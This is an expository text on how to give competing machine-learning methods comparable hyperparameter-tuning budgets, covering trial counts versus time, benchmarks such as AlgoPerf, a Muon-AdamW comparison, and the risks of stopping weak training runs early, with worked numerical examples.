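Another way to test whether tuning explains an improvement is to tune the old method with the same time and hardware the new one had. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve published scientific models. The agents could change anything, including the network and the loss. On six benchmarks, the researchers also ran one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same time and hardware but let it search only over the existing hyperparameters.

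The table gives the improvement over the published model, in percent. The second column shows whether the model was already tuned in its original paper, and the third is the average of four unrestricted runs.

| Benchmark | Already tuned? | Any change allowed | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | No | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| ATAT (astronomical objects) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
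| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9 | 4.6 |

On the two benchmarks with untuned baselines, tuning alone recovered almost half of the gain. On the last three, where the original researchers had run a hyperparameter search, it recovered about a tenth. ATAT's gains are too small to interpret. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what we would expect if a search had already found most of the easy improvements.

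The larger gains came from changes that hyperparameter search could not have made. On Mars-Bench, the agent switched to a different object detector. On PFDelta, it added the benchmark's own measure of physical error to the training loss. The four unrestricted PFDelta runs improved the model by 29.4% to 65.3%, and even the smallest improvement was about six times as large as the one from tuning.

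## Giving each method a comparable tuning budget

Researchers who tune each method separately still have to decide how much tuning each one should get. They can measure a tuning budget in trials, training steps, compute, time or human effort, and two searches with the same budget by one measure usually have different budgets by the others.

### Why the units disagree

Counting trials is the easiest way to measure a tuning budget, but it treats a run that fails after a minute the same as one that trains for a day. Counting training steps avoids this problem, though one method's steps can take several times as long as another's. Compute, measured in processor-hours, accounts for how long each step takes. Wall-clock time also depends on how many trials run in parallel, since five trials on five machines take no longer than one trial on one. Human effort includes choosing hyperparameter ranges,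 reading loss curves and fixing bugs, but hardly anyone records it.

In their comparison of Muon and AdamW, Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 configurations of each optimizer. Each tuning trial on a language model lasted 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens. In the full-length runs on the smaller language model, AdamW processed 116,300 tokens a second and Muon processed 43,879. At those speeds, the two searches compare as follows.

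| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 23 | 23 |
| Training steps | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Training time | 13.5 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Trials that fit into 36 minutes | about 61 | 23 |

Both searches used the same number of trials and steps, but Muon's took 2.7 times as long. A budget of 36 minutes per optimizer would have allowed 61 configurations of AdamW.

Time also depends on the quality of the code. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* describes a speech-recognition workload on which the programming framework PyTorch was twice as fast as another, JAX, because PyTorch had a custom routine for one type of layer. On other workloads PyTorch was up to 60% slower until the organisers adopted its newer features. After much engineering, most of the differences were within 12%. Without that work, a ranking of methods by time would partly have reflected which framework each one used.

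Human effort is the hardest part of a tuning budget to hold equal, and AI agents can now do much of that work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that tried to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimizer, the initialisation and related hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. If a new optimizer is tuned with 50 trials and then compared with that record, the difference will mostly reflect search effort.

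Even the agents spread their effort unevenly. When they tried a new optimizer, they sometimes tuned its special settings before retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect suspects that this led them to drop some promising optimizers.

### What 60 random trials can find

Suppose a share p of the search space contains good configurations. Each random trial misses that region with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n trials find it at least once is

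```
chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

With 60 independent, uniformly random trials, the chance that at least one lands in a region covering 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95.4%. If the region covers only 1%, the chance drops to 45.3%.

| Trials | Good region holds 10% | Holds 5% | Holds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.0% | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 95.4% | 45.3% |
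| 300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95.1% |

Random search needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of landing at least once in a region of good settings that fills 5% of the search space, and 299 trials if the region fills 1%. Giving two methods the same number of trials therefore favours the one whose good region fills a larger share of its search space.

For any method, 60 random trials have a 95.4% chance of including one of the top 5% of configurations, because the top 5% fills 5% of the search space by definition. But those configurations may be nearly as good as the best for one method and much worse than the best for another. The 95.4% figure therefore doesn't show that 60 trials are enough for any method, as people sometimes assume.

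The fraction of the search space that gives good results can shrink quickly as the number of hyperparameters grows. Bartunov and colleagues gave every learning rule 60 trials, although backpropagation had three hyperparameters to search and difference target propagation (DTP) had eight. If good values covered half of each range and the hyperparameters acted independently, the good region would be 1/2³ = 12.5% of backpropagation's search space and 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%, of DTP's. Sixty random trials would then have a 99.97% chance of hitting the good region at least once for backpropagation and a 21% chance for DTP. DTP would need 766 trials for a 95% chance.

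That estimate is pessimistic for DTP, because some settings usually matter little. If only four of the eight mattered, its good region would cover 6.25% of the space, and 60 trials would have a 98% chance of finding it. We can't say how much the equal budgets hurt DTP without knowing how many settings matter.

### When equal trials are fair

Suppose a sensitive method reaches 95% accuracy in 1% of its search space and 80% elsewhere, while an easy method reaches 92% in 10% of its space and 80% elsewhere. Their expected best accuracies follow.

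| Trials | Sensitive method | Easy method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| 20 | 82.7 | 90.5 |
| 60 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| 300 | 94.3 | 92.0 |

The sensitive method overtakes the easy one at about 160 trials. The easy method is therefore better for someone who will tune on a new task with 20 trials, and giving both methods equal trials is a fair way to measure ease of use. The same comparison is biased against the sensitive method when the question is whether a learning rule can reach high accuracy at all. At 60 trials, the sensitive method is 5 points behind on average, although its best configuration is 3 points ahead.

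Even a method's ease of use depends on the search space, as AdamW's narrow and broad ranges showed. Years of published advice have narrowed the sensible ranges for Adam, while a new learning rule may have no such advice. Adam's users benefit from that advice today, but we can learn little from it about how easy the new rule will be to use once people know it as well as they know Adam.

### Tuning until more trials stop helping

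The protocols researchers have proposed differ mostly in which of these users they are meant for. Choi and colleagues tuned every optimizer thoroughly, over ranges fitted to each workload, to see how well each optimizer could perform.

That approach doesn't show how much luck or effort the result took. Choi and colleagues considered their budgets realistic for practitioners. Teja S and colleagues replied that fitting the ranges to each problem assumes the experimenter already knows which values are sensible for that problem. Nobody knows this for a new learning rule.

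### The expected result after a given number of trials

Teja S and colleagues proposed to measure what someone should expect from a search of a given size. Each optimizer comes with a prior, one probability distribution per hyperparameter, which stays the same for every task. Their procedure, for one optimizer on one task with a budget of B trials, is

```
train many more than B configurations drawn from the prior
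store their validation losses in a library
repeat many times:
    draw B losses from the library
    record the best one
return the average of the recorded losses
```

The library makes it cheap to simulate thousands of searches of any size, and an exact formula can replace the repeated draws.

They argued that inventors should publish a prior with each optimizer. Because the inventors of Adam and SGD had not, they estimated the priors themselves. They ran a wide random search on each task, kept the configurations that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to the values of each hyperparameter in those configurations. They respected any bounds that an optimizer's inventors had given.

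The nine tasks were image classification on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers; image reconstruction on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST; predicting the next character of *War and Peace*; classifying film reviews; and minimising an artificial quadratic function. The table gives percentage accuracies for the six classification and prediction tasks. Each figure is a weighted average of the best accuracy found after one trial, two trials and so on, with more weight on the smaller budgets.

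| Task | Adam, learning rate only | Adam, all four settings | SGD, learning rate only | SGD, three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.2 |
| House numbers | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| *War and Peace* | 56.9 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 44.4 |
| Film reviews | 85.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 75.2 |

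Both SGD columns use momentum. One tunes the learning rate, momentum and weight decay, while the other fixes momentum at 0.9 and weight decay at 0.00001.

Tuning only the learning rate gave the higher score for both optimizers on all six tasks. On MNIST reconstruction, however, SGD's loss was 54.0 with momentum and weight decay fixed and 35.2 with both tuned, so the fixed values evidently didn't suit that task.

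Across all nine tasks, the SGD variants were about 20% worse at small budgets than Adam with only its learning rate tuned, and about 10% worse at large ones. Adam with all four settings tuned came within 2–3% of Adam with only its learning rate tuned at large budgets. On the film reviews, tuning only Adam's learning rate had about an 80% chance of giving the best result at small budgets, but beyond 50 trials, tuning the other settings too was likely to help.

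Teja S and colleagues overstate their case when they call their protocol almost entirely free of human bias, because they chose the 20% cut-off, the initial ranges and the shapes of the distributions. They also fitted the priors on the same tasks they used for the benchmark and didn't count those runs in the tuning budget, so someone with a new task may get worse results than the curves suggest.

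The priors also treat all settings as independent, which seems to have hurt SGD. Linking the learning rate and momentum during sampling improved SGD's results at small budgets and worsened them at large ones, but SGD still trailed Adam at every budget.

They checked that their conclusions held when they measured the budget in computation time. However, they counted update steps and assumed that a step takes about the same time for every optimizer. That assumption was reasonable for SGD and Adam, but it would be badly wrong for the Muon code that Akhtar and colleagues used.

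### Several fixed budgets, including none

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared 15 optimizers on eight tasks at four budgets: a single run with default settings, and random searches of 25, 50 and 75 trials. No optimizer was best on all the tasks, though Adam remained a strong choice. Trying several optimizers at their defaults worked about as well as tuning one of them.

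This protocol suits readers whose tuning budget is close to one of the four, including those who don't tune at all, a group most comparisons ignore. It can't show how a method would perform with several hundred trials.

Defaults can be poor even for methods advertised as easy to tune. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* tests optimizers that set their own learning rate. These optimizers did poorly on a benchmark of varied workloads when their other hyperparameters were left at the published defaults, and the researchers had to search for better values.

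A single configuration of an optimizer may not be good enough for every workload. Dahl and colleagues drew 100 configurations for each of four optimizers and compared their results on eight workloads with those from tuning separately for each workload. For each optimizer, they looked for the configuration whose largest shortfall on any workload was smallest. That shortfall was still 16.9% for NAdamW, 19.5% for AdamW, and 23.0% and 23.9% for the two versions of SGD with momentum.

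### Modelling how people tune

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, objected that random search overstates the effort of tuning. People watch their runs and abandon the bad ones, so a method with many obviously bad configurations takes them less effort to tune than random search suggests. To imitate this, the researchers tuned with Hyperband, an automatic search that stops weak runs early. In a study with human participants, Hyperband matched people's behaviour better than random search did. The researchers used Hyperband to compare seven optimizers and found no clear winner across tasks.

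Their protocol estimates how long someone starting from scratch would take to get a good model. Its weakness is that it may discard the best configurations of a method that learns slowly at first, before they catch up.

### AlgoPerf's two sets of rules

Dahl and colleagues designed the AlgoPerf benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organisers run it. The score depends on how long the algorithm takes to reach a target on each workload, so every entrant tunes for the same goal.

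Dahl and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet with AdamW for 233,333 steps and for 186,666. The median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference that was hard to detect given the variation between random seeds. Researchers who did not tune AdamW for speed could therefore report that their method matches a published AdamW result in 20% fewer steps, when AdamW could have done the same. The published run may have used more steps than it needed because nobody was trying to make it fast.

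AlgoPerf has one set of rules for algorithms that need tuning and another for those that don't.

| | External tuning, 2023 design | External tuning, first competition | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per study | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Studies | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Result of a study | Fastest trial | Fastest trial | The only run |
| Score on a workload | Median of the studies | Median of the studies | Median of the studies |
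| Time limit | Standard | Standard | Three times the standard |

Under external tuning, entrants supply either one search space for all workloads or a fixed list of configurations. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes this as a search with parallel resources that ends when one configuration reaches the target. The five studies represent five people tuning the algorithm independently, and the median is the result a typical person would get. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must make any adjustments for the workload during the single timed run.

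Taking the median makes luck much less useful. An algorithm must reach the target in at least three of five studies, or its time counts as infinite. If each study draws its own configurations at random, an algorithm needs a 50% chance of reaching the target in each study to have a 50% chance of passing overall.

```
20 trials:  1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.5    p = 3.4%
 5 trials:  1 − (1 − p)⁵  = 0.5    p = 12.9%
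```

The organisers cut the trials from 20 to five, which almost quadrupled the share of settings in the search space that have to work. Only one algorithm passed on the ResNet-50 image workload. Three others, including the baseline, reached the target in at least one study but not in three.

### What the AlgoPerf competition found

The first competition drew 18 submissions from ten teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* reports that the external-tuning winner was a version of Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, which was on average about 28% faster than the NAdamW baseline. It won because it trained nearly all the workloads reliably. It was the fastest on only two of the eight main workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry.

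The self-tuning winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not use the usual planned decay of the learning rate. It was about 8% faster than the self-tuning baseline, and no other self-tuning entry beat the baseline.

The organisers also compared Schedule-Free AdamW with the baseline from the external rules. On the seven workloads that both could train, Schedule-Free AdamW took about 10% less time on one machine, while the baseline used five to try different configurations. If all five machines run until one reaches the target, Schedule-Free AdamW used 0.9/5 = 18% as much machine time. Shampoo was still about 24% faster in wall-clock time, so a laboratory with idle machines might prefer it, while someone paying by the hour might prefer Schedule-Free AdamW.

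The average speedups need some care because the penalty for failure was mild. When an algorithm failed to reach a target, the organisers recorded the time limit as its time. One entry had a valid time on only four of the eight workloads and still came third in average speedup.

The scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. To reduce the computing time, the organisers recommended shorter time limits and three studies instead of five. MLCommons has since replaced the one-off competition with a leaderboard that accepts new algorithms at any time (*Highlight rolling leaderboard*). In the 2026 results for self-tuning algorithms, Kasimbeg and colleagues rank entries by wall-clock time, then check how the ranking changes when they count steps instead of time or relax the targets.

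AlgoPerf measures how quickly a fully specified algorithm can reach a known target on standard hardware. Entrants can learn from the target and time limit what error is achievable and roughly how long training should take, which they wouldn't know on a new problem. The self-tuning rules also don't count work done beforehand, so an entrant may run a compute-intensive search and write the winning configuration into the code, provided that the same configuration serves every workload. That search can matter a lot, as the two scores of 0.314 and 0.423 for the same Muon code showed.

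### Muon and AdamW with 23 configurations each

The October 2026 benchmark by Akhtar and colleagues measures data, time and tuning effort in one experiment. Its four workloads are two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and a 2.7-million-parameter image classifier trained on two versions of CIFAR-100. One version has the same number of images in every class, and in the other the largest class has about 100 times as many images as the smallest.

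They chose each configuration using short runs with one seed, then trained those configurations at full length with five new seeds. The table shows how much lower Muon's validation loss was than AdamW's, averaged over training. Negative values mean AdamW did better.

| Workload | Muon's speed relative to AdamW | Muon's advantage, equal data | Muon's advantage, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 38% | 3.25% | −6.96% |
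| Larger language model | 47% | 4.46% | −3.38% |
| Images, balanced classes | 34% | 16.98% | 19.68% |
| Images, unbalanced classes | 41% | 22.44% | 22.31% |

At equal time, Muon has trained on less than half as much data as AdamW. On images, it learns enough from each example to make up for the smaller amount of data, but on text it doesn't. For the larger language model, AdamW's final loss at equal time is 0.73% lower, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so it is unclear which optimizer does better.

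Akhtar and colleagues chose the configurations that learned most from a given amount of data, then used the same ones for the comparison at equal time. If they had tuned for speed, they might have chosen a faster version of Muon. In a separate test with one seed, they cut the number of iterations in Muon's matrix calculation from five to three, which saved 22% of the training time and made the average loss 0.74% worse. This change would narrow AdamW's lead on text, but they did not test whether it would put Muon ahead.

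To measure tuning effort, they shuffled the 23 configurations 10,000 times and recorded the best result among the first few each time. Regret is how much worse that result is than the best of all 23, as a percentage.

| Configurations tried | AdamW's expected regret | Muon's expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Because regret compares each optimizer with its own best result, Muon can have the higher regret and still have the lower loss. With one random configuration, Muon comes out ahead if its tuned advantage is larger than

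```
1 − 1.0752 / 1.1366 = 5.4%
```

At equal data, Muon's advantage is larger than the threshold on images and smaller on text. With five configurations, the threshold drops to about 1.2%, and Muon should be ahead on all four workloads. This is a rough estimate because it applies the average regret to every workload and combines short tuning runs with full-length ones.

The regret after one configuration probably overstates how hard either optimizer is to tune, because the pool includes values few people would start with. The first 12 configurations came from an initial grid, the next six extended its edges, and the last five tested low and high learning rates and strong weight decay. A different pool could also change which optimizer has the higher regret.

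On the single A100 GPU in these tests, the optimizer step took 56–70% of the training time with Muon and 6–9% with AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues cite work on an 8-billion-parameter model in which Muon's slowdown was much smaller. Faster code would improve Muon's results at equal time but not at equal data. In the language models, Muon updated only 27% and 42% of the parameters and AdamW updated the rest, so the advantage at equal data could differ in larger models where Muon updates a greater share.

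### Setting the budget

If a comparison is meant to show what practitioners will get, the tuning budget should match what they would use, measured in the resource that limits them. If that resource is time and one method's steps take twice as long, that method gets half as many trials with the same number of steps. If the comparison is meant to show what a method can achieve, tuning should continue until more trials no longer improve either method, even if one needs far more trials than the other.

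A simple check of whether a method needs more trials is to draw random halves of its finished trials and see how much worse the best result usually is. In the invented example, going from 30 to 60 trials raises the expected best accuracy by 0.5 points for the easy method and 2.9 points for the sensitive one, so the sensitive method clearly needs more trials.

The check can fail in the case that matters most, when the search misses a method's good region entirely. This happens to the sensitive method in 55% of searches with 60 trials. Every trial then scores 80%, so the search looks finished. If a method shows no improvement and scores far below its inventors' reported results, it is worth running their published configuration before concluding that the method is weak.

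## Stopping weak runs early

A researcher can fit more configurations into a tuning budget by stopping weak-looking runs early. This often saves more than 90% of the training. It can also change which method wins the comparison, because a method's best configurations may start slowly and be stopped before they improve.

### Two meanings of early stopping

Early stopping usually means ending a run once its validation score stops improving, and keeping the weights from its best epoch. *Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization* (2019) gives a typical rule that uses only the run's own scores and stops the run if accuracy has not improved in the last 10 steps. The main danger is a plateau before a planned drop in the learning rate. If a run stalls at epoch 15 and the rate is due to drop at epoch 30, stopping after 10 epochs without improvement ends the run at epoch 25,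 before the drop can improve its score.

Early discarding means abandoning a configuration based on how its run compares with the others (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*). A discarded run may still be improving quickly, and nobody learns how well it would have performed by the end.

### From a single cut to Hyperband

The simplest form of discarding is a single cut. Suppose a search has 60 configurations and a full run takes 500 epochs. Training them all takes 30,000 epochs. Training all 60 for 10 epochs and continuing only the leader takes

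```
60 × 10 + 1 × 490 = 1,090 epochs
```

That is less than 4% of the full cost, and it is how Bartunov and colleagues could afford their ImageNet search.

The median rule checks runs throughout training. The version in *Open Source Vizier* (2022), which describes Google's tuning software, averages each completed run's scores up to the current step. It stops a new run if its best score so far is below the median of those averages. Suppose three completed runs had these accuracies in their first three epochs: 40, 50 and 60%; 30, 60 and 75%; and 20, 30 and 40%. Their averages are 50, 55 and 30%, so the median is 50%. A new run with a best accuracy of 52% at epoch 3 continues, although two of the three completed runs had passed that level by then. The rule is lenient while scores are rising because the averages include the poor early epochs.

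*Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020) reports that the median rule worked at least as well as stopping based on predictions from linear and random-forest models. Its developers knew that a configuration that looks poor early can end up the best. They tried letting 10 trials finish before applying the rule, but dropped this safeguard because it improved the final result only slightly and reduced the time saved. Dropping it makes sense for someone who just wants a good model, but when comparing methods, a slight improvement may be as large as the difference between them.

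Implementations of the median rule differ. By default, the tuning library Ray compares trials by elapsed time and starts after 60 seconds. Syne Tune, another library, requires the user to choose the unit of progress and sets a default grace period of one unit. The unit matters when methods run at different speeds. If AdamW's trials are pooled with those of the slower Muon code that Akhtar and colleagues used, a rule based on time will tend to stop Muon's runs.

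Successive halving makes several cuts. It gives every configuration the same small amount of training, discards the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. With the same 60 configurations and a first cut at epoch 10, it could go like this.

| Train up to epoch | Configurations | Epochs of training added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 |
| 20 | 30 | 300 |
| 40 | 15 | 300 |
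| 80 | 7 | 280 |
| 160 | 3 | 240 |
| 500 | 1 | 340 |

The total is 2,060 epochs, about twice as many as with the single cut, but the last three candidates are judged after 160 epochs of training instead of 10.

A researcher using successive halving on a fixed budget must choose whether to start many configurations and cut them very early or start a few and give each more time. The better choice depends on how soon good configurations stand out, which is usually unknown. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) therefore ran successive halving several times, with a different compromise each time. They call each run a bracket. Here are the brackets for a maximum of 81 epochs when a third of the configurations are kept at each cut.

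| Configurations started | First cut after epoch | Configurations trained for all 81 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | no cut | 5 |

In this example, Hyperband starts 128 configurations and trains 10 of them fully. If survivors resume from saved weights, this takes 1,404 epochs, compared with 10,368 for training all 128 fully. The last bracket is ordinary random search, which protects against early scores being useless.

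In one test on MNIST, the second bracket worked best and the full Hyperband procedure did nearly as well. In larger tests on CIFAR-10 and on rotated digits with background images, repeating the most aggressive bracket beat everything else. Researchers still use Hyperband to avoid guessing which bracket will work best. *HyperMC* (2026), for example, uses it to tune algorithms that draw samples from probability distributions.

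### When learning curves cross

All these procedures assume that a run that is behind at the cut will still be behind at the end. Li and colleagues give a condition under which this is certain. If two configurations will end with losses ν₁ and ν₂, where ν₂ is the higher, the cut is safe once both runs are guaranteed to stay

```
less than (ν₂ − ν₁) / 2 from their final losses
```

If two runs will end with losses of 0.30 and 0.34, both have to be within 0.02 of their final loss before the weaker one can be stopped safely. The closer the final losses are, the longer both runs have to continue.

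A low learning rate can easily break the assumption. In an invented example, two configurations on a ten-class task both start at the 90% error of random guessing, and t is the number of epochs.

```
high learning rate    error = 10 + 80 e^(−t/5)
low learning rate     error =  7 + 83 e^(−t/50)
```

| Epoch | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.8% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 18.2% |
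| 160 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 200 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 500 | 10.0% | 7.0% |

The low rate finishes 3 points ahead, but the curves don't cross until about epoch 166. The single cut at epoch 10 therefore discards it. The successive halving schedule above would also discard it if it compared the two rates at any of its cuts, even the one at epoch 160.

When learning rules are compared, the harm from early stopping depends on how many of each rule's configurations start slowly and how good those configurations are. Suppose a search tries 60 configurations of a rule, with final accuracies spread evenly between 80% and 95%, and early stopping always discards the slow starters but keeps the best of the fast ones. The best of n configurations drawn from that range has an average accuracy of 80 + 15n/(n + 1) percent.

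| Configurations of the learning rule | Best accuracy without the cut | With the cut | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slow starters | 94.8 | 94.8 | 0 |
| Half start slowly, same final accuracies | 94.8 | 94.5 | 0.2 |
| 90% start slowly, same final accuracies | 94.8 | 92.9 | 1.9 |
| Half start slowly and finish 3 points higher | 97.5 | 94.5 | 3.0 |

Cutting slow starters has little effect on the result if they are no better than the others and plenty of fast ones remain, but it has a large effect if they include the best configurations. The rule in the last row beats the rule in the first by 2.8 points without the cut but trails it by 0.2 with the cut, even though both rules had the same number of trials and the same stopping procedure.

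### Short-horizon bias

Learning-rate decay can make curves cross even later. Most long runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and much of the benefit of a high rate shows up only then.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, explain this with a loss that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Because each batch gives a noisy gradient, a high learning rate keeps the weights bouncing in the steep directions, which raises the loss. A low rate damps the bouncing, so it looks better at first, but only a high rate makes good progress along the flat directions. When the high rate is later lowered, the bouncing dies down and the weights keep the progress they made along the flat directions.

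Two weights are enough to show the effect. One is steep, with a curvature of 1 and noisy gradients, and has already settled into its usual bouncing. The other is flat, with a curvature of 0.01 and no noise, and starts 5 units from its best value. With learning rate α and noise of variance 1,

```
loss above the minimum    ½ × (steep² + 0.01 × flat²)
average of steep²         α / (2 − α)
flat after t steps        5 × (1 − 0.01 α)ᵗ
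```

| Loss above the minimum | α = 0.5 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 steps | 0.242 | 0.132 |
| After 500 steps | 0.167 | 0.089 |
| After 50 more steps at a tenth of the rate | 0.015 | 0.084 |

At step 500 the low rate is still clearly ahead. The high rate has by then brought the flat weight to within 0.4 of its best value, compared with 3.9 for the low rate, but the bouncing hides this progress. Stopping whichever run is behind at any point in the first 500 steps would therefore keep the wrong configuration.

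Wu and colleagues call this short-horizon bias. When they automatically tuned neural networks' hyperparameters to minimize the loss after 100 steps, the chosen learning rates were multiple orders of magnitude too low.

Here the cut favours a learning rate that is too low, whereas in the previous example it favoured one that was too high. A very early cut favours runs that get through the initial drop in error fastest, while a later cut, still before the learning rate decays, favours runs whose error fluctuates least. So a researcher can't correct the bias by always choosing a higher rate or always choosing a lower one.

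The bias may also differ between optimizers. In Wu and colleagues' model, it disappears when the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction. They suggested, but did not test, that optimizers that even out the curvature might be less affected. If they are right, stopping runs at the same point would hurt plain SGD more than a matrix-based optimizer. Learning-rate decay also matters in real comparisons, since Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers change during it.

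One remedy is to decay the learning rate briefly in every run before comparing them. In the example, adding the 50 low-rate steps at step 50 instead of step 500 gives losses of 0.086 for the high rate and 0.127 for the low one, so the right configuration already leads. The runs that are kept then resume from the weights saved before the decay. This takes extra training, but far less than finishing every run.

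### How often the cut does harm

In ordinary searches, stopping weak runs very early often works. In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023), Egelé, Guyon and colleagues trained 200 random configurations for one epoch, then trained the best three for the full 100. This took 500 epochs instead of 20,000, and on a dataset about ship propulsion the final test error was similar to that of the full search. Successive halving and Hyperband did no better than stopping once after the first epoch, and they used at least four times as many epochs. Results on the other standard benchmarks were similar, and Egelé and colleagues concluded that the field needs harder ones.

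Egele and colleagues repeated the experiment on 17 tasks in 2024, again with fully connected networks. Stopping weak runs after a fixed number of epochs was rarely worse than more complex methods, including ones that predict the rest of each learning curve. On most tasks, one epoch was enough to find a configuration about as good as the full search found, though on several others the full search found a significantly better one.

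The learning curves suggest why one epoch works so well. On one task, about a third of the networks ended up worse than a model that always gives the same answer, and on three others about 80% did. The search space for the classification tasks included learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, so it contained many configurations that could never work. One epoch is enough to reject those, but it may be far too short to separate a configuration that will reach 93% from one that will reach 94%, and differences of that size often decide a comparison of learning algorithms.

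Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested how successive halving performs when learning curves cross. They ran it on 72 datasets with two groups of five standard classifiers, one chosen because its learning curves rarely cross and the other because its curves often do. In the first group, successive halving almost always picked the best classifier or the runner-up. In the second group, it missed both about 80% of the time when the first comparison used only 16 training examples, which is worse than the 60% expected from picking at random. The difference between the groups was smaller when the first comparison used 59 examples.

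The curves in *LCDB 1.1* show accuracy against the number of training examples, not epochs, and the datasets are tables rather than images or text, so the percentages are weak evidence about neural network training. But this experiment is closer to a comparison of learning rules in one respect, because the candidates were different algorithms rather than configurations of one algorithm. Pooling backpropagation and target propagation runs and stopping those that trail early would carry the same risk.

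Keeping more finalists also reduces the risk. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) simulated searches over 256 configurations of networks that predict ad clicks. They made no cuts in the first tenth of training. When they kept at least 32 finalists, the best configuration was among them in all 100 simulated searches for each of three architectures. They also tried predicting the rest of each learning curve, hoping to keep slow starters with less compute. The predictions were competitive, but they needed some finished runs to learn from, and using that compute for extra finalists worked better.

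Stopping weak runs early is fairly safe when the search space contains many very poor configurations, several configurations are kept, and the cut comes after the initial drop in error. It is risky when the leading configurations perform similarly, only one is kept, or the learning rate has not yet decayed.

### Data that change over time

Advertising models train on a stream of new data, so their loss rises and falls with the difficulty of each day's data. Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* that, over 24 days of click data, this variation was much larger than the differences between configurations. A run's loss on an easy day could therefore be lower than a stronger run's loss on a hard day.

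The losses of different configurations rose and fell together, so Isik and colleagues compared runs by the difference in their losses at the same point in the stream, which removes most of the shared variation. They also made predictions for groups of similar examples and trained on only half of the ads nobody clicked. Together, these methods reduced the computation needed for the search by up to a factor of 10. The three configurations ranked highest were on average within 0.1% of the true top three, which is about the effect of changing the random seed. A simpler version halved the computation in an industrial system with roughly 100 times as much data.

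Subtracting the variation that runs share works only if they use the same data. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually creates its own data by acting, so there may be none to subtract. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some seeds produce highly successful agents while others stagnate, even with the same method and environment. Stopping runs based on one seed may discard a good configuration because its seed was unlucky. How a researcher summarises each learning curve may also change which runs successive halving keeps.

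### Abandoned runs in a histogram

Many papers show the scores of all the configurations they tried, to indicate how sensitive a method is to tuning. Runs stopped early have no final score, and the usual ways of handling them give very different impressions of that sensitivity.

Suppose eight configurations of one method have these accuracies at the cut and would have the following ones after full training.

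| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut | 70 | 78 | 75 | 60 | 72 | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| After full training | 92 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 10 |

A, B, C and E have the top four scores at the cut, so they continue. The researcher can leave out the other four, use their scores at the cut as if they were final, or fill in a typical value.

| Treatment of the abandoned runs | Mean | Median | Scores below 70 |
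|---|---|---|---|
| Finish them all | 74.5 | 86.5 | 2 of 8 |
| Leave them out | 89.5 | 90.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Freeze them at the cut | 62.9 | 72.5 | 4 of 8 |
| Fill in the median of the finished runs | 90.0 | 90.5 | 0 of 8 |

Leaving the abandoned runs out of the histogram makes the method look almost insensitive to its hyperparameters. Including them at the scores they had when they were stopped makes it look more sensitive than it is, especially if its configurations start slowly. For example, D would have reached 88% but appears in the histogram at 60%. If one method's runs all finish and a slower method's runs are stopped at epoch 10, much of the difference between their histograms will come from stopping the slower method's runs early.

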